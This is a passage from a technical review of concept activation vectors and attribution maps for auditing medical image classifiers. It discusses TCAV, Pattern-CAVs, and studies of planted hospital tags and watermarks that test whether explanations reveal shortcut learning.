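| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 | −0.4 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score depends only on the signs, so if the sensitivity of image 2 were −8 instead of −0.8, it would still be 0.6, even though the average sensitivity would fall from 0.2 to about −1.2. The five images don't have to show the concept, because the score describes how the model would respond to slightly more of it.

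### Comparison with random images

A classifier trained on any two sets of images produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Scores for meaningless directions should average 0.5 because each direction is as likely as its opposite. In the example, reversing the CAV to (−0.6, −0.8) changes the score from 3/5 to 2/5, and the two scores average 1/2.

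In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline instead of assuming it. They trained further CAVs to separate one random set from another and tested whether the concept's scores differed from those of the random CAVs. The baseline was usually very close to 0.5.

A significant result may still be small. If scores vary by about 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs easily passes the significance test. TCAV also needs at least one non-linear step between the chosen layer and the output. Without one, every image has the same gradient, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers.

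### Which signs mattered at which grade

At grade 4, Kim and colleagues found high TCAV scores for signs that doctors associate with that grade, namely scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye, and new vessels with fibrous tissue. They found a low score for venous beading, an uneven swelling of the veins that doctors don't associate with grade 4. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) spells out the abbreviations in Kim and colleagues' chart.

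Kim and colleagues, like the doctors who grade these photographs, treat the laser scars as a diagnostic sign. But the scars result from treatment, as do the chest drains in the pneumothorax images, and a model that relied heavily on them could miss severe disease in untreated patients.

At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, a sign more typical of grade 2 that Kim and colleagues describe as aneurysms. They compared this mismatch with the model's errors and found that the model often classified grade 1 photographs as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at grade 1.

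The mismatch pointed to a real weakness but does not fully explain the error. A high score at grade 1 means that more HMA raises the grade 1 score, which by itself would make the model choose grade 1 more often. To explain the overgrading, HMA would have to raise the grade 2 score by more. Kim and colleagues did not report that comparison or test whether editing HMA out of photographs changed the grade.

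Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the exercise with public data and six signs. For each sign, they used 45 photographs that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 that did not. They balanced the other signs between the two groups. They calculated the scores on 50 test photographs per grade.

| Grade | Signs with high TCAV scores |
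|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms |
| 2 | Abnormal vessels within the retina (IRMA), soft exudates, microaneurysms |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, IRMA |
| 4 | New vessels, followed by hard exudates and haemorrhages |

Most of this agrees with the grading rules. The exception is IRMA, which ranked highest at grade 2 although doctors associate it mainly with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the photographs and found IRMA in several labelled grade 2. The model had therefore learned a pattern that was in its data, and the mismatch may reflect the labels more than a fault in the network. The model also graded several grade 3 photographs as grade 2.

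Both retinopathy studies evaluate TCAV mainly by its agreement with what doctors expect, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model. The network that Storås and Sundgaard tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the five grades) of only 62.3%, so it must depart from the grading rules somewhere, and a faithful test should reveal those departures.

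### A test with planted captions

To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in everyday photographs captioned with the class name. In some training sets, they replaced the correct caption with a random word on a share of the images, which made the caption a less reliable shortcut. They then removed the captions from test images. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

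The TCAV scores closely matched these results. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and all had high scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and their scores for the picture concept rose.

Kim and colleagues also showed pixel maps from two gradient-based attribution methods to 50 online workers, who rated the importance of the picture and the caption. Using the maps, the workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Workers who answered wrongly were about as confident as those who answered correctly. The experiment did not include LRP, and the workers saw only four images per task, so it doesn't show how well an experienced auditor would do with a large set of relevance maps.

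### Measures instead of yes or no

Many clinical signs are matters of degree. When pathologists grade breast cancer, they consider how large the cell nuclei are and how irregular they look, and every nucleus has some size. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the yes-or-no classifier with a linear regression. They measured a property c, such as the average area of the nuclei, in each example image and looked for the vector v that best predicts it from the activations:

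c ≈ v · a(x).

This regression concept vector, v, points in the direction in which the measure increases fastest. The sensitivity is the directional derivative of the class score along v. If the measure is nucleus size, a positive sensitivity means that larger nuclei would raise the tumour score.

They also proposed an alternative to the TCAV score that takes the size of the sensitivities into account:

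Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities).

R² measures how well the regression fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. A concept that the layer barely encodes therefore gets a Br score near zero. The five sensitivities in the earlier example have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.77. With an R² of 0.5, Br would be 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.77, or about 0.13. Finally, Graziani and colleagues divide all the Br scores by the largest absolute value, so one concept always reaches 1 or −1, however weak its effect.

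They applied the method to a network that distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 92.4% accuracy in small patches of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. For the concepts, they used 300 patches of breast tissue from a separate dataset in which the nuclei were already outlined. From these outlines they calculated the area of the nuclei, two measures of shape and three of texture.

Texture had the clearest effects. Contrast, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br score of 0.25, so more contrast raised the tumour score in three quarters of the test patches. Correlation, which measures how closely the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br score of −1, so more correlation usually lowered the tumour score. The result for nucleus area also differed significantly from chance. Graziani and colleagues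 connect the texture results to hyperchromatism, the dark staining of abnormal nuclei that pathologists look for.

The Br score also helped to remove a doubtful result. The Euler coefficient, one of the shape measures, had a regression fit that varied greatly between runs, which suggests that its vector was close to random. It was still significant in the test on TCAV scores (p = 0.01), but not in the test on Br scores (p = 1.0).

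The texture results need some caution in an audit because the contrast of a nucleus depends on the stain and the scanner as well as on the disease. The network could therefore be using a difference between laboratories, though Graziani and colleagues reduced this risk by standardising the stain colours. Also, the vectors came from breast tissue and the test patches from lymph nodes, and a direction that represents contrast in one may not represent it equally well in the other.

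### When a good classifier gives a bad direction

TCAV assumes that the classifier's weights point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be false even when the classifier works perfectly.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations a1 = signal + noise and a2 = noise. The signal is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The noise is anything else that affects the units, such as the brightness of the photograph.

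| Image | Signal | Noise | a1 | a2 | a1 − a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, bright | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept, dark | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| No concept, bright | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No concept, dark | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The activation a1 alone cannot separate the images, because it is higher for the bright image without the concept than for the dark image with it. Subtracting a2 cancels the brightness and separates them perfectly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image raises a1 by 1 and leaves a2 unchanged, which means the signal lies along (1, 0).

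This difference can reverse the result of an audit. If the diagnosis score is a1 + 2·a2, its gradient is (1, 2), and adding the concept raises the score by 1. Along the classifier's direction, (1, −1), the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1. If the diagnosis score is −a2, the concept has no effect, but the sensitivity along (1, −1) is 1 for every image, so the auditor would report a false positive. The significance test does not catch these errors, because training the classifier gives roughly the same wrong direction with each new random set.

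Pahde and colleagues correct this by turning the regression around. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, they predict each activation from the concept label t, which is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others. The resulting vector, the Pattern-CAV, is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t).

Here cov(a, t) is the covariance, which measures how much each activation rises and falls with the label, and var(t) is the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. In the table, these averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the Pattern-CAV is (1, 0), which is the true direction.

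The noise cancels because bright and dark images are equally common in both groups. If most of the images with the concept had been bright, the Pattern-CAV would have included brightness too. Pattern-CAVs therefore do not prevent false positives from correlated concepts.

An ordinary CAV is also sensitive to the scale of the activations. If a unit's values become 1,000 times larger, a classifier needs only a thousandth of the weight on that unit to make the same decision, even though the concept now changes the unit's value by 1,000 times as much. The Pattern-CAV's entry for that unit correctly grows with the unit's values. Rescaling the activations before training helps ordinary CAVs, but Pahde and colleagues found that the Pattern-CAV still matched the true direction better.

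### How well the correction works

Pahde and colleagues planted artefacts in images so that they would know the true direction. One was a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset. They defined the true direction as the difference between an image's activations with and without the artefact. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined most closely, the Pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than an ordinary CAV. The ordinary CAV was better at separating images with the artefact from images without it, and they recommend it for that purpose.

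A test of TCAV itself used computer-generated birds. A single body part, such as the wing, defined each class, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. With the Pattern-CAV, the TCAV scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, compared with only one for ordinary CAVs. The comparison ignored whether scores were above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1.

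Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to reduce their models' reliance on the timestamp, by penalising any sensitivity along the CAV during training. They then used LRP to measure the share of relevance on the timestamp. In the VGG16 network, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the Pattern-CAV, but only to 55% with the most common type of ordinary CAV. In the other two networks it hardly changed, falling from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

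The accuracy results differ for one of those two, ResNet18. On test images that all had a timestamp, correction with the more accurate direction raised accuracy from 54% to 73%, while no ordinary CAV raised it above 60%. The more accurate direction therefore helped weaken the shortcut. However, accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%, so the correction also removed some useful information.

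### The choice of layer

Each CAV is computed for one layer, and a CAV for the same concept in another layer may give the opposite result. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured shapes. For one class, the concept "cross" scored above the random baseline in one layer and below it in the next, although the classifiers used to derive the CAVs were more than 93% accurate in both.

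They prove that, because of the non-linear units between layers, a step along a CAV in one layer cannot in general match a fixed step in a later layer for every image. A ReLU unit's output cannot fall below zero, so lowering its input by 2 might reduce the output from 3 to 1 for one image but only from 1 to 0 for another. The two layers therefore test somewhat different versions of the concept.

Nicolson and colleagues compared layers for 16 concepts and six classes in a network trained on everyday photographs. The layers split evenly in only 2.1% of cases, but in 14% at least a quarter of them disagreed with the majority. In a melanoma classifier, "ruler" appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another. The accuracy of the two layers' CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other. They recommend testing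 several layers. An auditor who reports only one could unintentionally pick the layer that confirms a suspicion.

### The choice of example images

Chance differences between random sets also change the result. In the five-image example, a different random set might turn the CAV by about 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity of image 4 then changes from 0.2 to −0.2, and the TCAV score drops from 3/5 to 2/5, so the concept appears to lower the class score instead of raising it.

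Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this effect mathematically and in experiments. With ten times as many random images, the variance of the CAV falls to about a tenth. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't fall in the same way, because sensitivities at or near zero keep changing sign however small the remaining variation in the CAV is. They therefore recommend dividing the random images into many sets of modest size and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to a tenth of that of a single run.

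Averaging cannot correct a poor choice of images. In their melanoma study, Nicolson and colleagues first compared photographs showing clinical signs with random photographs, but the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Replacing the random photographs with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%. However, the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should be opposites, now resembled each other more than they resembled the CAVs for other concepts, probably because both used the same negative images and so partly represented the presence of any visible vessels. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

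A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the example images. If the stripes are always on the left, the CAV may miss the model's response to stripes elsewhere. An auditor testing for a hospital tag would therefore need examples with the tag in different corners.

An auditor can check a CAV by sorting other images by how similar their activations are to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example images. If the top images for "microaneurysm" all came from one type of camera, the auditor would know that the problem was in the example images.

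### The cost of labelled examples

Someone has to find and label the example images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue slides, describes this as trading annotation effort for explanations that clinicians can check directly. TCAV requires fairly little labeling because only the example images need concept labels, and those images can come from outside the training data. A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for every training image.

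Even a modest number of example images can be hard to find. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute CAVs, recommends at least 60 images per concept. Kim and colleagues found 30 enough for some everyday objects. Anyone can collect such images with a search engine, but identifying retinal signs requires an expert. The public collections that Storås and Sundgaard used contain 42,374 photographs with a grade, but only 2,769 with outlines of individual signs. Only one collection marks new vessels, the defining sign of grade 4, and 49 of its photographs show them.

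## Hospital tags planted in hand and knee X-rays

The online workers who read pixel maps for Kim and colleagues knew that the caption was a possible shortcut, but an auditor who receives a finished model from another team may have no such hint. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of an engineer who must check a knee arthritis model before a hospital uses it, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital tag. They tested whether attribution methods and TCAV would reveal such a problem, applying both to models with the same planted artefacts.

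### Faulty and clean models

The team used two sets of X-rays and a set of photographs of ten dog breeds. The model had to sort children's hand X-rays (12,282 for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing) into five stages of bone maturity, from infancy to after puberty. The knee X-rays (5,778 for training, 826 for validation and 1,656 for testing) show osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint that doctors grade from 0 to 4. The team used both a small network with six layers and ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers.

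To create a shortcut, the team altered the training images of a single class. In one version of the hand data, every pre-puberty X-ray had the hospital tag "MGH". In a second version, these X-rays had a pair of vertical stripes, and in a third, a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but a person could easily overlook the blur.

To check that a model had learned an artefact, Adebayo and colleagues took images without it that the model did not assign to the altered class. They added the artefact and measured the share of images that switched to that class, which they call the spurious score. If 135 out of 150 X-rays switched to "pre-puberty" when the tag was added, the score would be 0.9. They treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

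These thresholds make it clear which models rely on the shortcut, but they exclude models that rely on it moderately. A pneumothorax model that uses both the chest drain and real signs of a collapsed lung could well fall between the thresholds.

### Four comparisons between maps

The team defined the ideal map for a faulty model and a tagged X-ray as one that highlights only the tag. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how closely two images agree in brightness, contrast and local pattern. Identical images score 1. The team treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

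| Comparison | First map | Second map | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Faulty model, image with artefact | Ideal map | high |
| Unknown shortcut | Faulty model, image without artefact | Clean model, image without artefact | low |
| False alarm | Clean model, image with artefact | Faulty model, image with artefact | low |
| False alarm against ideal map | Clean model, image with artefact | Ideal map for the faulty model | low |

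The comparison for unknown shortcuts simulates an audit in which the auditor has only images without the artefact. If the faulty model's maps look like a clean model's, they give the auditor no reason to suspect the model. The two false-alarm comparisons test whether a map highlights the artefact even when the model does not use it.

### Maps that highlight an unused tag

The team tested four attribution methods. The simplest shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients resembles the Expected Gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used, but uses only a black image as its reference. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive values pass back through each ReLU unit.

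These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. When the model did rely on it, guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map. For the plain gradient, similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 with a faulty model and 0.56 with a clean one. An auditor who sees only one map from one model would have trouble telling a faulty model from a clean one.

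The difference was even smaller in the other datasets. For the knee X-rays, the faulty models' maps scored only 0.01 to 0.13 higher in similarity to the ideal map than the clean models' maps, depending on the method. For the dog photographs, the difference was in the wrong direction for the plain gradient, with a similarity of 0.71 for faulty models and 0.76 for clean ones.

A clean model may still respond slightly to the tag, since the threshold lets the tag change the prediction for up to a tenth of the images. This slight response is unlikely to explain such small differences. A tag is also a bright object with sharp edges, and *Feature salience* (2026) reports that explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is for the task.

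Guided backpropagation is also insensitive to changes in a network's later layers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found this weakness in methods that pass back mainly positive values. The later layers combine the evidence into a diagnosis, so a map that does not depend on them can show the tag clearly without showing whether the model uses it.

With the blurred background, the methods failed even when the shortcut was known. Similarity to the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays and 0.13 to 0.31 for the knee X-rays. Real images can contain similar shortcuts, such as the differences in sharpness between positive and negative X-rays in the COVIDx dataset.

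### Concept tests on the same models

For TCAV, the team chose six concepts that a radiologist would use to judge a child's bone age: three groups of finger joints, the wrist, and the ends of the radius and the ulna, the two bones of the forearm. A radiologist annotated 325 example images for each concept. The team also added the three artefacts as concepts, and trained 100 linear classifiers per concept to allow for chance variation.

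The team compared sets of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. TCAV detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when these were among the tested concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur, even when the team tested for blur specifically.

When the team compared only the scores for the anatomical concepts, leaving out the artefact, they found no significant difference between faulty and clean models for any of the three artefacts. An auditor who tested only the six parts of the hand would therefore have found nothing unusual about a model that classified X-rays by their hospital tag. This limitation is serious because many plausible anatomical scores could easily reassure the auditor.

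Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false positives than the attribution methods, because it did not indicate that clean models relied on the artefacts. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on the maps. They report whether the differences were significant but not how large they were, and they do not make clear which sets of scores the false-alarm test compared. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) later reported evidence against this conclusion in *ICON decomposition*, finding that concept vectors can flag artefacts that were absent from a skin-cancer model's training data.

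Some methods try to find concepts automatically, which would remove the need to name the tag. One of them, ACE, divides images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts for TCAV to test, so it misses any concept that never becomes a separate segment. When the team tried ACE's segmentation step on their altered images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

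The team also tested a third kind of explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had a tag, a faulty model's ranking placed tagged training images higher. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. But that share increased when the model was faulty, so an auditor who relied on it would have trusted the faulty model more.

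### A user study with dog breeds

A map could be far from ideal and still help a person, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners. Participants rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or the influence ranking, or only the model's predictions.

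The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. A warning without an explanation did not help, and those participants rated it 4. Participants who had a warning and SmoothGrad did not reject the model either, even though a map can show a tag directly. TCAV may have been easier to use because it scores a named concept, whereas the reader of a map has to decide how much highlighting is too much.

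The ratings are somewhat less discouraging than the paper's title. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Even in the most successful condition, its median was only one point below the clean model's.

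It is unclear how these results carry over to medical images. Most people know what a dog looks like and would find it odd if a map highlighted a tag instead of the animal. Someone without medical training could not judge a map of a child's wrist as easily. A radiologist could, and might also recognise a hospital tag at once, but the study did not test radiologists on X-rays.

### Problems with the measures

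The ideal map assumes that a faulty model uses only the tag. A spurious score above 0.85 shows that the tag can usually override the rest of the image, but the model may still use the bones, especially when they agree with the tag. A faithful map would then highlight both and receive a lower score.

The figures for unknown shortcuts are also difficult to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and clean models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the team's own scale, so the maps differed even on X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut. That is reasonable in practice, because an auditor rarely has a clean model for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not identify its cause. But the conclusion does not follow from the figures alone. Two clean models trained from different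 random starting points might also produce different maps, and the results do not include that comparison.

Perhaps the most important objection is that, in the comparison for unknown shortcuts, none of the images the auditor sees contains the artefact. In a real audit, the held-out images often come from the same hospitals as the training images, so many would have the tag, and an auditor could notice it in the maps without having suspected it. DeGrave and colleagues found the side markers in COVID-19 X-rays this way.

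Adebayo and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that the auditor has to examine images with the tag and compute the map for the class that the tag predicts. A map for "late puberty" might not reveal a tag that the model associates with "pre-puberty". Their results suggest that the methods can help to confirm a visible shortcut that the auditor already suspects, although the maps' false positives make even that confirmation uncertain.

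### Training a classifier to recognise faulty models

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to the study with a different test. They objected that it measured each kind of explanation on a different scale. A map similarity of 0.65 and a significant difference in TCAV scores have no common unit, so comparing them cannot show which method is better. They also separated two questions that the study had combined: whether an explanation contains information about a shortcut, and whether a person can see it.

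Their test replaces the person with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether the model behind an explanation was faulty. They then tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new images. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, or EDS. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

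Cardozo and colleagues first tried the measures on artificial explanations. Maps of random noise had an EDS of 0.512, as expected, because they contain no information about the model. On the earlier measure for known shortcuts, however, the same maps scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal ones. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between two random images, so the result probably depends on details such as how the maps are scaled. It is still a good reason not to treat a similarity of 0.65 or 0.81 as a measure of how good a method is.

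They then tested three real methods on two sets of computer-generated images: dSprites, which contains flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which contains simple objects in a room. The planted artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Integrated Gradients produced the maps, TraceIn produced the influence rankings, and Concept Model Extraction, which uses a model's activations to predict whether named concepts are present, produced the concept explanations.

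| Dataset and artefact | Maps | Influence ranking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every method scored above 0.5, and the maps scored almost perfectly on 3dshapes. The classifier could even identify faulty models from maps of images that lacked the artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it, with an accuracy of at least 98% on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

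This result is consistent with the user study, because a person looking at a map cannot use information that only a trained classifier can extract. It suggests that better tools could extract more from the same explanations. But the classifier had a large advantage over any real auditor, because it was trained on 70 models with exactly the shortcut it had to detect. A hospital that buys one model has no such collection, and a team would need to know the shortcut already to build one.

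The classifier may also have recognised something other than reliance on the artefact. The faulty and clean models learned from different images, which could have made their explanations differ in other ways. The low scores for concepts are weak evidence about TCAV, because Concept Model Extraction is a different method and gives the classifier only a few numbers per image, while a map gives it one per pixel.

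### Tags, bright lines and covered corners in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on a more realistic task. They trained models to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays from CheXpert, and planted an artefact in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, or a slanted dark area covering the lower part of the image. The test images had the same share of artefacts, and the AUC rose with that share to almost 1. As with the chest drains, the shortcut could not be detected from the AUC.

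The main measure is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall within the most highlighted 10% of the map. Unlike a comparison with an ideal map, it does not penalise a method for also highlighting the heart. A second measure compares the maps for the same X-ray with and without the artefact, which should differ if the artefact changed the prediction.

They tested five methods on a ResNet-50:

- Guided backpropagation
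- Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the activations and gradients of a late layer
- LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score
- SHAP, which also hides patches, but averages each patch's effect over many combinations
- Gifsplanation, which alters the image until the prediction changes

They also tested Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and computes the diagnosis from that map with a simple formula.

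SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of its patches and a long line does not. Attri-Net was the only method that showed the lines in a form people could interpret. But Attri-Net is itself a model, so an auditor can't apply it to an existing one.

Guided backpropagation highlighted the artefacts about equally whether or not the training images had contained them, which agrees with its high false-alarm scores on the hand X-rays. But Sun and colleagues included only images whose prediction changed when they added or removed the artefact, even for models trained without it. The artefact therefore affected every prediction they examined. Some of the highlighting would be correct, so the result is weaker evidence of false positives than it first appears.

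The study included neither LRP nor a concept method, and nobody had to interpret the maps. Sun and colleagues consider experiments with people the decisive test of whether explanations are useful.

### Tests that include LRP

Adebayo and colleagues left LRP out of their 2022 study, explaining that they chose the methods that had ranked highest in their 2020 study. But in that earlier study, both versions of LRP scored above guided backpropagation, which they included in 2022.

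In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and a network learned to distinguish the animals by their backgrounds. With the animals removed, the network still classified the backgrounds with 97% accuracy. The team compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. LRP had a similarity of 0.65 with the epsilon rule and 0.69 with the A-flat preset, which Bassi and Attux used on COVID-19 X-rays. Most gradient methods scored between 0.62 and 0.70, and guided backpropagation scored 0.58.

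LRP therefore found a known, very large shortcut about as well as the gradient methods did. These figures come from a network that used the background, so they do not measure how often LRP highlights features that a model ignores. The A-flat preset may be especially prone to such false positives because, like guided backpropagation, it passes on mostly positive values.

The 2020 study also had 54 participants rate dog-breed classifiers using maps from gradient methods, but not LRP. Most of those who saw the faulty model noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it.

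Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tested whether people can use LRP to confirm a shortcut. They trained two networks on everyday photographs. One relied on a thick black border around the image, and cropping out the border lowered its class score by 31% on average. The other network hardly responded to the border. Each of 125 participants saw 14 explanations from a single method, half from each network, and decided whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

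| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Participants rated LRP's maps the clearest, but their answers were only slightly better than guessing, even though they knew which artefact to look for. The maps sometimes assigned high relevance to the border even for the network that did not use it. Participants were most confident with the method that had the fewest correct answers.

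Concept relevance propagation (CRP) did much better. It restricts LRP to chosen inner units, which gives one map per concept. Participants saw the four most relevant concepts, each with a map, example images and a short label. The labels may account for part of the improvement, because they gave participants some of the interpretation that an auditor would normally have to supply. A program generated the labels, and the researchers edited them where necessary. The participants were also members of the public looking at everyday photographs, and a black border is a much simpler shortcut than most shortcuts in medical images.

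To look for unknown shortcuts, an auditor can use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the LRP maps of many images to find unusual groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to separate images with a shortcut from images without one. They found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images did not follow the pattern.

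## Whether a highlighted watermark proves reliance

Much of the confidence in LRP as a detector of shortcuts goes back to a study of two models that recognised horses in photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 everyday photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image with hand-designed measurements and classifies the summary with a linear formula. The two models recognised horses about equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of horses above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

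The network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the watermarks.

The team then erased the watermark from a horse picture. The older model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When the team pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. The map had suggested where to look, but the edits showed that the older model relied on the watermark.

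Later work sometimes skipped the second step. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different neural network on the same task, found high relevance on the watermark in one horse picture and took this to confirm that the network used the shortcut. Such a claim also covers images whose maps nobody has examined. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a COVID-19 model relies on a hospital's watermark mean that it does so for any X-ray with the watermark.

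### Models that learned the watermark and models that did not

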